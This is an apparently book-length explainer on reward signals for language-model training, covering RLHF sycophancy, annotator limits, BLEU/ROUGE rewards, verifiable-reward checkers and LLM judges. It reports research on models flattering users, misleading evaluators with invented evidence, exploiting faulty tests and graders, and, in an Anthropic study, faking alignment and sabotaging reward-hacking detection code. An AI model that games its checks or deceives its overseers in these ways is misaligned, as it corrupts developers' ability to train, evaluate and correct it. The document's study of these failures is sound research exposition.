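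Sycophancy still appears in later measurements. SycEval (2025) challenged models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on mathematical and medical questions and reported sycophancy in 58% of cases, but most of these were changes from a wrong answer to a right one. The models moved to a wrong answer in about 15% of cases. On BrokenMath, a set of plausible but false mathematical claims, the best model tested went along with the claim 29% of the time. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than its predecessor, so developers can evidently reduce it, at least on their own tests.

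OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of sycophancy in a deployed product. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the model had started to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings can favour agreeable responses, so the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

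OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how adding a useful signal can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal $1-w$, the honest reply scores higher when $0.2(1-w)>0.4w$, or $w<1/3$. Raising $w$ from 0.3 to 0.4 would therefore make training favour the flattering reply instead of the honest one.

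OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI released it based on that result. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

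The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, and the update had just trained the model to score well on them. The testers' unease was more informative because they were comparing the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles.

### More convincing without being more correct

Training could also make wrong answers harder to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then asked people to judge answers from the models before and after training, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The 35 people judging answers about passages had three minutes for each, and the ten students judging programs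 had ten minutes for each.

The share of correct answers barely changed, but people approved more answers.

| Task | Source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Reward model trained on judgments of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages | Reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

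After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed all the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Many researchers cited this as a natural example of RLHF teaching a model to deceive. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported serious problems in the training code. The code cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible.

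When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage and used the newer Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as reward rose, as it had in the original study, so the cuts may not fully explain the original result. They tested only the general reward model on the passage task and didn't repeat the human study. The software had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, which puts that result in doubt but doesn't refute it.

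Wen and colleagues defended leaving out the passage as realistic, because people with little time can't check a long text either. That is a fair point about hurried annotators, but without the passage the models had almost no way to earn reward by being right, so they were left to earn it by being convincing. The result therefore applies best to questions where neither the policy nor the scorer has the facts. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the policy can often give accurate answers.

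### Differences that annotators fail to notice

A nearly even split can hide a large difference in quality, as with the wrong drug dose that most annotators missed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models an annotator's choice as

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

$\Delta$ is how much better A seems after careful consideration. The attention multiplier $\beta$ is the fraction of that difference that affects the choice, and $\eta$ is the effect of something unrelated to quality, such as a familiar format.

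Suppose B contains a dangerous drug interaction, so $\Delta=3$, but it is hard to spot, so $\beta=0.1$. With $\eta=0$, 57% of annotators choose A. The split would be the same for a trivial difference of $\Delta=0.3$ that everyone noticed ($\beta=1$). The labels depend only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so collecting more of them can't distinguish the two cases. If B is also laid out more attractively, so $\eta=-0.5$, only 45% choose A, and collecting more labels makes the reward model more likely to rank B above A, even though A is better.

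Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even if most annotators are right about every pair. Suppose annotators compare three answers about a medicine. A gives the right dose and an important warning in a paragraph. B gives the right dose in a table, with no warning. C has the same table with the wrong dose. B and C differ in one visible number, so 90% of annotators choose B. Comparing either table with the paragraph is tedious, so only 55% choose A over B, and only 55% choose A over C.

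If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their total share of wins. The totals are 1.10 for A, 1.35 for B and 0.55 for C. The fitted scores are about 0.80, 1.16 and 0, so training would favour B over A, even though A is the best answer and wins both of its comparisons.

In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses, Xing found preference cycles too large to be sampling noise. Either uneven attention or differences in taste between voters would produce such cycles, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which did. In a separate experiment on visual comparisons, people's response times contained information about the size of a difference that their choices did not. Developers might learn something from recording how long annotators take.

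### When people want different things

Ranking by total wins is called the *Borda count*, after an eighteenth-century voting method. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary reward modelling implicitly does this when the data omits something that affected people's choices. They call the missing information *hidden context*, and an important example is who is judging.

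Suppose parents ask for a snack recipe for a school party, and one response suggests peanut cookies while the other suggests oat cookies. Nine in ten parents find the peanut recipe better by 1 unit. The tenth has a child with a peanut allergy and finds the oat recipe better by 20 units. Averaged over all parents, the oat recipe is better by $0.1\times20-0.9\times1=1.1$. But each parent's choice counts equally, however strong the preference, so the reward model scores the peanut recipe higher by $\log 9\approx2.2$. If the prompt had mentioned the allergy, the reward model could have learned both preferences.

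The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose 60% of people rank a brief answer first, a medium one second and a long one last, while the other 40% rank them medium, long, brief. If each person compares every pair, the medium answer wins the most comparisons, an average of 1.4 per person against 1.2 for the brief one, which seems a reasonable compromise. But if the developer never samples long answers, the brief answer wins by 60% to 40%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

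Some statistical methods assume that such disagreement reflects how reliable people are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) gives everyone the same underlying reward and multiplies it by a reliability that can depend on facts about the person, such as age. This makes sense for questions with a right answer, where experts should count for more. In the cookie example, however, it would give parents of allergic children a negative reliability, which Liu, Lu and Sun interpret as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that the response suits some people and not others.

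Newer datasets record who gave each judgment. PRISM (2024) collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 language models. The narrower range of responses limits what annotators can express. If all the responses to a moral question take a similar view, people who disagree may choose the same one, and the data will show agreement. Asking a model for deliberately different responses made the differences between people easier to learn.

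### Whether a policy can exceed its evaluators

People can often judge what they couldn't produce. The researchers who taught a simulated robot to do backflips couldn't have controlled its joints, but they could tell a good flip from a bad one. If this holds for text, a policy can become better than its annotators at writing proofs or essays, because the annotators only have to recognise improvements.

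An evaluator's judgments don't have to be very accurate to improve a policy. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct, and an evaluator approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Keeping only the approved answers raises the correct share to 46%. If each policy trained on the approved answers matches their correct share, and the evaluator stays equally accurate, two more rounds of training and filtering raise the share to 77%.

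The evaluator's accuracy changes if some errors are harder to see than others. For example, half the wrong answers might be obvious errors, which the evaluator approves 10% of the time, and the other half subtle errors, which it approves as often as correct answers.

| | Correct | Obviously wrong | Subtly wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 35% | 35% | 45% |
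| After one round | 43% | 6% | 50% | 72% |
| After two rounds | 46% | 1% | 53% | 79% |

Selection removes the obvious errors but not the subtle ones, because the evaluator can't tell those from correct answers. The share of correct answers therefore never exceeds about 46%. The share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves also grows, and after one round it has risen about as much as in the experiments of Wen and colleagues. So a rise of this kind needn't mean that a model has learned any new skill in persuasion.

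Whether judging work is easier than producing it depends on the task. A backflip is over in a second, and the judge can see all of it. Checking a summary of a long report may require reading the report, which takes about as long as writing a summary. The effects of medical advice appear only later, and to someone other than the judge.

In *critique assistance*, a language model points out possible flaws before a person decides, to help them notice subtle errors. If this cut the approval of subtle errors in the example from 80% to 40%, correct answers would make up 76% after two rounds instead of 46%. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues found that people given model-written critiques of summaries noted about 50% more flaws, including some in summaries written deliberately to mislead. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained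 a model to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers and found errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone and caught a similar number of real ones. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistance hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. A critic trained on human approval might also learn to write critiques that merely sound right.

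Another reply accepts that the labels contain errors and hopes the model won't copy them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the fallible human. It labeled examples, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. Their measure was the share of the possible improvement that the larger model achieved:

$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

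The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Student models consistently did better than their supervisors. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 when the loss included a term that favored the model's own confident predictions over the labels. The larger model had already learned a lot about the tasks in pretraining, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do.

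Students did much worse as reward models trained on ChatGPT's preference data, usually recovering only about a tenth of the gap. The method works best when the supervisor's mistakes are hard to predict, since a student can't easily imitate them. A preference for long, confident or agreeable answers is easy to predict from the text, and a stronger model may learn it more accurately than a weak one.

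## Automatic metrics and programmatic checks as rewards

A program can also score responses. It applies the same rule to every response, costs almost nothing to run, and does not reward flattery. But it is hard to find a rule whose scores match response quality. Early rules rewarded a response for resembling an existing human-written text. Most newer rules check a specific property of the response, such as whether its final answer is correct.

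### Counting shared word sequences

Researchers designed BLEU to evaluate machine translation and ROUGE to evaluate summaries. Both count the word sequences that a response shares with a *reference*, a translation or summary that is supposed to be good.

For BLEU, let $p_n$ be the share of the response's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the reference. A sequence counts at most as many times as the reference contains it, so repeating "the" earns nothing. With $c$ words in the response and $r$ in the reference,

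$$\text{BLEU}=\min\big(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\big)\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor penalises responses that are shorter than the reference. Without it, a two-word response with both words in the right order could score very highly.

ROUGE has several versions. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's two-word sequences that also appear in the response. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

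Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the plan to close the library", and compare two responses:

| | "The council approved the plan to close the library" | "Councillors voted against closing the library" |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 8 of 9 | 2 of 6 |
| Two-word sequences | 6 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Three-word sequences | 4 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Four-word sequences | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
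| BLEU | 0.66 | 0 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The sentence that gets the decision backwards scores much higher on both metrics. Such cases matter less when researchers compare whole systems, because a system that translates badly will usually share fewer sequences with the references over thousands of sentences. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) found that ROUGE tracks human judgment well across systems but could hardly pick out the summaries people liked among 2,500 individual ones. Reinforcement learning needs a metric that can tell good individual responses from bad ones, because each update compares responses to the same prompt.

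### Training on BLEU and ROUGE

Researchers were training models to predict the next word and then evaluating them with BLEU or ROUGE, which supervised learning couldn't optimise directly. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) tried these metrics as rewards because a policy gradient could optimise them directly.

Reinforcement learning from a random policy didn't work at all, so Ranzato and colleagues started with a supervised model, applied reinforcement learning only to the last two or three words of each sentence, and gradually extended it to the whole sentence. BLEU rose from 17.7 to 20.7 on German-to-English translation, and ROUGE-2 rose from 13.0 to 16.2 on writing headlines for news articles.

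The headline models' BLEU scores are less encouraging. Training on BLEU raised the score from the supervised model's 8.16 to 9.32, but training on ROUGE lowered it to 5.80. Both metrics count overlap with the same headlines, so a model that had learned to write better headlines should have improved on both. One example article warned that Greece risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures. The trained model's headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which copies a long sequence of words but drops the "if".

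A year later, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports training on GLEU, a variant of BLEU that suits single sentences better, and testing whether people could see the improvement. BLEU is zero for any sentence without a matching four-word sequence, however good the rest is. GLEU pools all sequences of one to four words and takes the smaller of two shares: the share of the response's sequences found in the reference, and the share of the reference's sequences found in the response. The two library sentences would score 0.70 and 0.10, so the paraphrase gets some reward.

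| English to French | BLEU | Human rating, 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system, supervised training only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | | 4.82 |

Moving from the old system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. At that rate, the further 0.81 BLEU points from reinforcement learning should have raised the rating by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02. Google's researchers acknowledged that raters saw only 500 examples, which may have been too few to show a small improvement. Still, they doubted the benefit enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data.

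Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarize news articles using ROUGE-L as the reward, and people found its summaries clearly worse than those of a model trained without that reward. Five people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
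| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the worst summaries. One, about a racing driver who missed a Grand Prix, starts well and then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Each fragment adds a few more words that match the reference. This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, while the supervised model's readable summary of the same article scored 41.6.

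Adding the supervised loss to the objective solved the readability problem by penalizing unnatural text, much as a KL penalty does. (Google's researchers also mixed in a supervised loss, which may be why their translations didn't degrade.) The added loss didn't make the summaries accurate; the combined model's summary of the same article still mixed up who was whose team-mate.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* compared ROUGE directly with reward models. The test used *best-of-N* sampling instead of reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes $N$ summaries of a post and the scorer picks the one with the highest score, so increasing $N$ selects more strongly for high scores without changing the model. The test used values of $N$ up to 2,048. Quality, as judged by labelers, peaked at a smaller $N$ and at a much lower level when ROUGE picked the summaries than when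 the reward models did.

ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from models trained on human feedback, which is the level of chance. The reward models still agreed with labelers on 62% of those pairs. They could also detect errors like the one in the library example. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time.

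### Why BLEU worked for instruction following

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU helped train a chatbot, which was surprising after these results because a question to a chatbot can have thousands of good answers. They first took about 900 pairs of responses that users had compared on Chatbot Arena, had strong language models write reference answers, and checked how often users had preferred the response with the higher BLEU score.

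| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from a strong model | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the largest reward model.) They then trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using either BLEU or the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the reward. A language model graded the results on four benchmarks, with these averages:

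| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, on the reference answers | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with random scores | 35.3 | 25.8 | |

BLEU came close to the reward model on two of the models, slightly beat it on the third, and was up to 48 times faster to compute. It also seems to have made responses more factual on two of three sets of questions. The human evaluation is weaker evidence. Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of responses and rated BLEU's as good or better in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases, so the second annotator preferred the reward model's response in the other 47.5%.

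Much of the difference from the earlier results probably comes from the references. Paulus and colleagues used the highlights that news sites print beside their articles. OpenAI's labelers later rated such highlights below the first three sentences of the article (5.54 against 6.23 out of 7). The researchers examined 20 cases where the labelers had a strong preference, and in ten of them the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article, so a model can't learn to summarize well by imitating them. Chang and colleagues took their training references from an existing collection, written partly by people and partly by models such as ChatGPT. These references were mostly better than what a 7-billion-parameter model would write unaided.

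BLEU therefore depends on the quality of the reference and can't reward a response for being better than the reference. Labelers preferred summaries from OpenAI's summarization policies to the human-written references, yet these policies scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models did.

The starting model also matters. A modern pretrained model writes fluently, so all eight responses in a GRPO group are likely to be readable, and differences in overlap come more often from facts or requested formatting than from fluency. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response with the right headings and the figure 6.1 billion scored 0.18, while a rambling response with several wrong figures scored 0.10.

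The training was also brief, at about 40,000 responses. InstructGPT's policies each generated 256,000, and BLEU might not work as well over a run of that length. Even in this short run, the 3-billion-parameter model began 51.6% of its responses with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency from pretraining. The model trained with the reward model showed a similar tendency with "Sure!".

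BLEU did badly on mathematics, because ½ and 0.5 share no words. There, a program can ignore the wording and check the answer.

### Rewards that a program can verify

The RLHF Book traces the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) to Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2024. In RLVR, a program checks whether a response meets a condition, and the reward is typically 1 or 0.

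| Check | What the program does | How good work can fail | How bad work can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | extracts the final answer and compares it with a known one | unusual notation | a lucky guess, or wrong reasoning that reaches the right number |
| Unit tests | runs the code on chosen inputs | a test requires a detail the task never mentioned | a mistake on inputs that no test covers |
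| Format check | counts words, or tries to read the output as structured data | the rule is stricter than the request | the content is nonsense |
| Formal proof | checks each step against the rules of logic | the argument is sound but skips a step the program needs | the formal statement differs from the theorem someone meant |

Formal proof comes closest to a perfect check. In a language such as Lean, if the software accepts a proof, the proof is valid for the statement as written. But someone still has to translate the problem into that statement, and a small mistake can make a hard theorem trivial.

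DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made the approach famous. Its developers first trained a version called R1-Zero using only answer and format checks, with no supervised stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages because nothing in the reward discouraged that. According to the RLHF Book, the reinforcement learning for R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, or 5% of the total including pretraining. Developers have since used more compute, and by 2026 a single experiment on how to scale up this kind of training could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours.

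Verifiable rewards aren't human feedback, because nobody's opinion of the response affects the score. A wrong answer that would convince every annotator still gets 0. People choose the problems and write the reference answers or tests beforehand, and their mistakes become errors in the checker.

Most developers use both programmatic checks and reward models, because a check covers only part of what a user wants. A correct solution may still be unreadable or rude. For the final version of R1, DeepSeek kept the programmatic checks for mathematics and code and added reward models for general requests. The RLHF Book describes a similar division in current practice, in which preference training mostly shapes style and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves performance on tasks with checkable answers.

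Adding the check's score to the reward model's score can let the reward model determine the whole update on easy problems. If all four responses to a problem are correct, the check gives each of them 1, so only the reward model's scores differ. In implementations that divide by the standard deviation, a tiny bonus from the reward model then counts as much as a large one.

### What errors in the checker do

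Suppose the checker rejects a correct answer with probability $a$ and accepts a wrong one with probability $b$. If the policy is right with probability $p$, its expected score is

$$p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b \;=\; b+(1-a-b)\,p$$

With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$, this is $0.1+0.7p$. The score still rises with the policy's accuracy, but only 70% as fast. If the errors are *uniform*, meaning that the same $a$ applies to every correct answer and the same $b$ to every wrong one, the average gradient points in the same direction as it would without errors but is 30% shorter, so learning is slower.

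The slope depends only on $a+b$, but the two kinds of error aren't equally harmful. The number of samples needed to tell which of two slightly different methods succeeds more often is proportional to the variance of the score divided by the square of the slope. On a hard problem, where either method works about 5% of the time, a checker with $a=0.3$ and $b=0$ needs about 1.5 times as many samples as a perfect checker. One with $a=0$ and $b=0.3$ needs nearly ten times as many, because most of the answers it accepts are wrong. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also found that false acceptances lowered final performance more than false rejections did in agents that learned from the scores of vision-language models.

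Errors in a real checker are rarely uniform. Suppose one trick always passes and so scores 1, perhaps because the program that compares answers crashes on a certain input and the training code counts a crash as a success. Honest work that is right 60% of the time scores $0.1+0.7\times0.6=0.52$ on average, and even flawless honest work averages only 0.8. Training will therefore favour the trick at every level of skill. Many RLVR recipes also omit the KL penalty, which would slow the shift towards the trick.

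Training can reinforce the trick only if the policy produces it. If the policy produces it once in 100,000 responses, a run that samples 40,000 responses has about a two-in-three chance of never including it. If earlier training raises that rate to once in 1,000, the trick will appear about 40 times. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on these errors, gives this difference in starting rates as one reason why similar models respond differently to the same faulty checker. In one experiment it cites, Llama 3.1 8B resisted exploiting the reward even after the researchers primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

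A wrong answer key can do the same damage if its errors match the model's own. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment in which every label was an incorrect answer generated by a model. The policy already tended to give those answers, so it collected about 2.5 times as much reward as it did with correct labels. Its accuracy fell, which the reward alone would not have shown.

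### Learning from random rewards

If a program ignores the response and flips a coin, then $a=b=0.5$ and the slope is zero, so the policy should learn nothing. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by about 24.

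The result didn't carry over to other model families. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen's training data was collected.

Shao and colleagues' explanation involves clipping, which typically stops upward pushes on a token at 1.2 times its old probability and downward pushes at 0.8 times. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach 1.2 times that value, because a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never stops its upward pushes. Its downward pushes stop at 0.72. Random pushes in both directions therefore make already likely tokens more likely on average. In Qwen, this strengthened habits such as working through problems in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics.

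*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems that no model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this explanation to the newer Qwen3-8B and argues that the training activates memorised shortcuts.

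Neither account is settled. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that finds the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and reports gains on some models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's responses are. The experiments use different prompts, settings and models, so it's hard to say which explanation is right, and several could be.

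Part of the gain may not have needed any training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting one worked example in the prompt raised the same model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%. About a fifth of the model's answers to MATH-500 had been trailing off into repetition, which can prevent it from giving a final answer. Shao and colleagues themselves raised its score by 19.4 points with an irrelevant prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers in this area, including *Spurious Rewards*, often compare the trained model with a badly prompted one. They argue that training should at least beat good prompting before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

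A gain on one model and one old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a reward is good. Training with random rewards is an easy control. When Chang and colleagues tried it, the larger Qwen model's score rose by one point and the smaller one's fell by more than four, so the gains from training with BLEU must have come from the BLEU scores themselves.

### Faulty tests and exploited tests

Tests for code are probably the most widely used checks on long tasks, and many of them are wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined the 138 problems models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions.

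These were the hardest-looking problems, so the rate for the whole set is presumably lower. But SWE-bench is a carefully filtered benchmark, and developers build thousands of training tasks in the same way, from a project's history and its tests, with much less checking. If a test rejects *every* correct solution, $a=1$ for that task and honest attempts all score 0. When every response in a group scores 0, the equal scores cancel out and do no harm. But if one response passes by exploiting the test, training rewards only that exploit on that task.

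A policy can exploit coding tests by writing code that handles only the tested cases, or by interfering with the grader so that it reports success. Developers can respond by hiding some of the tests, keeping the grader out of the policy's reach, and trying many deliberately wrong answers on the grader before training. They still can't be sure of finding every weakness, and a policy that writes hundreds of thousands of attempts searches more thoroughly than most reviewers.

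A model that learns to exploit tests can also start to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a pretrained model about ways of exploiting graders, then trained it on coding environments from the company's own production runs that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to exploit them, as expected, but it also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

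Anthropic then applied ordinary RLHF with chat prompts. The model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, which those prompts didn't cover. Using more varied prompts worked better, and so did preventing the exploits.

Another remedy was to leave the exploits in place and state in the training prompt that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to exploit it, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewarded actions were much the same, so the score can't have caused the difference. The most likely explanation is that a model learns something general about breaking rules when it is rewarded for cheating against its instructions, but not when it is rewarded for cheating with permission.

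The researchers chose vulnerable environments and told the model how to exploit them, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training. But it does mean that a developer who finds an exploit late in a run shouldn't assume that fixing the test will undo what the model learned from the exploit.

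## Language models as judges

When a program can't check a response, developers can have another language model, called a *judge model*, grade it against written criteria. The criteria can differ from prompt to prompt, and developers don't have to collect thousands of comparisons first. But the judge makes mistakes, and training rewards the policy for producing responses that the judge overrates.

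### From a verdict to a number

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions for its judges. The judge receives the user's prompt, a response and a numbered list of criteria. For each criterion, it writes an explanation and then a verdict of true or false, which lets the verdict draw on the explanation. The verdict should be "true" only if the response meets every part of the criterion. Ordinary software then reads the verdicts and computes the reward.

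A simpler method is to have the judge give one grade $g$ from 1 to 10, which software can rescale with $(g-1)/9$, so a 7 becomes 0.67. Such grades are coarse, and if all four responses to a prompt get a 7, they give GRPO no training signal.

Comparing responses with each other produces fewer ties. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the judge compares every pair of responses to the same prompt, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four responses, one that beats two of the other three scores 0.67. The rewards in a group always average 0.5, however good the responses are, so a developer can't tell from the average reward whether the policy is improving.

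A judge can also predict what a program would report. Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025), in *PIPER*, trained a model to write scripts that install everything a software project needs. Running each script in its own container would have been expensive, so a judge read the script and predicted its exit code (0 means that it finished without an error) and the number $n$ of missing imports a checking program would find. A formula turned the predictions into a reward:

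$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the response contains no script}\\ 0 & \text{if the predicted exit code is not 0}\\ \max(1-n/100,\;0) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A script that the judge predicts will finish with 12 missing imports scores 0.88. On a separate set of 420 projects, the starting model succeeded on 32 within five attempts, and on 77 after reinforcement learning on the judge's predictions. A program did the counting in that test, so the improvement can't merely be higher scores from the judge.

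### AI labels and trained judges

In these examples the judge is a general-purpose model following a prompt, and its verdicts go straight into the reward. Developers originally used judges to replace the annotators who label preference pairs for a reward model.

Anthropic introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). In a first, supervised stage, a model criticised and revised its own responses. The researchers then showed a judge two responses to a prompt and a principle, such as one favouring the less harmful response, drawn at random from a short list. They used the judge's probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" as the label. They trained an ordinary reward model on these labels, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, and used it to score the policy.

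When the judge reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% worked better. A label of 60% corresponds to a gap of only about 0.4 between two scores, so no single confident verdict could push the scores far apart.

*RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) then compared AI and human labels by training a policy on each to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the AI-labeled policy's summaries to the supervised model's 71% of the time, and the human-labeled policy's 73% of the time. When people compared the two policies with each other, they preferred each equally often. This is strong evidence for using the cheaper AI labels on short summaries, which are easy to judge. It is weaker evidence for using them on tasks where a judge might lack the necessary knowledge.

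A *generative reward model* is a language model trained specifically to judge responses. It usually writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or picks a winner. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one by reinforcement learning on pairs where the better response is already known. The judge earns a reward of 1 if it picks that response in both orderings of the pair. This reward depends only on the verdicts, so a judge can earn it with poor reasoning.

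### Rubrics

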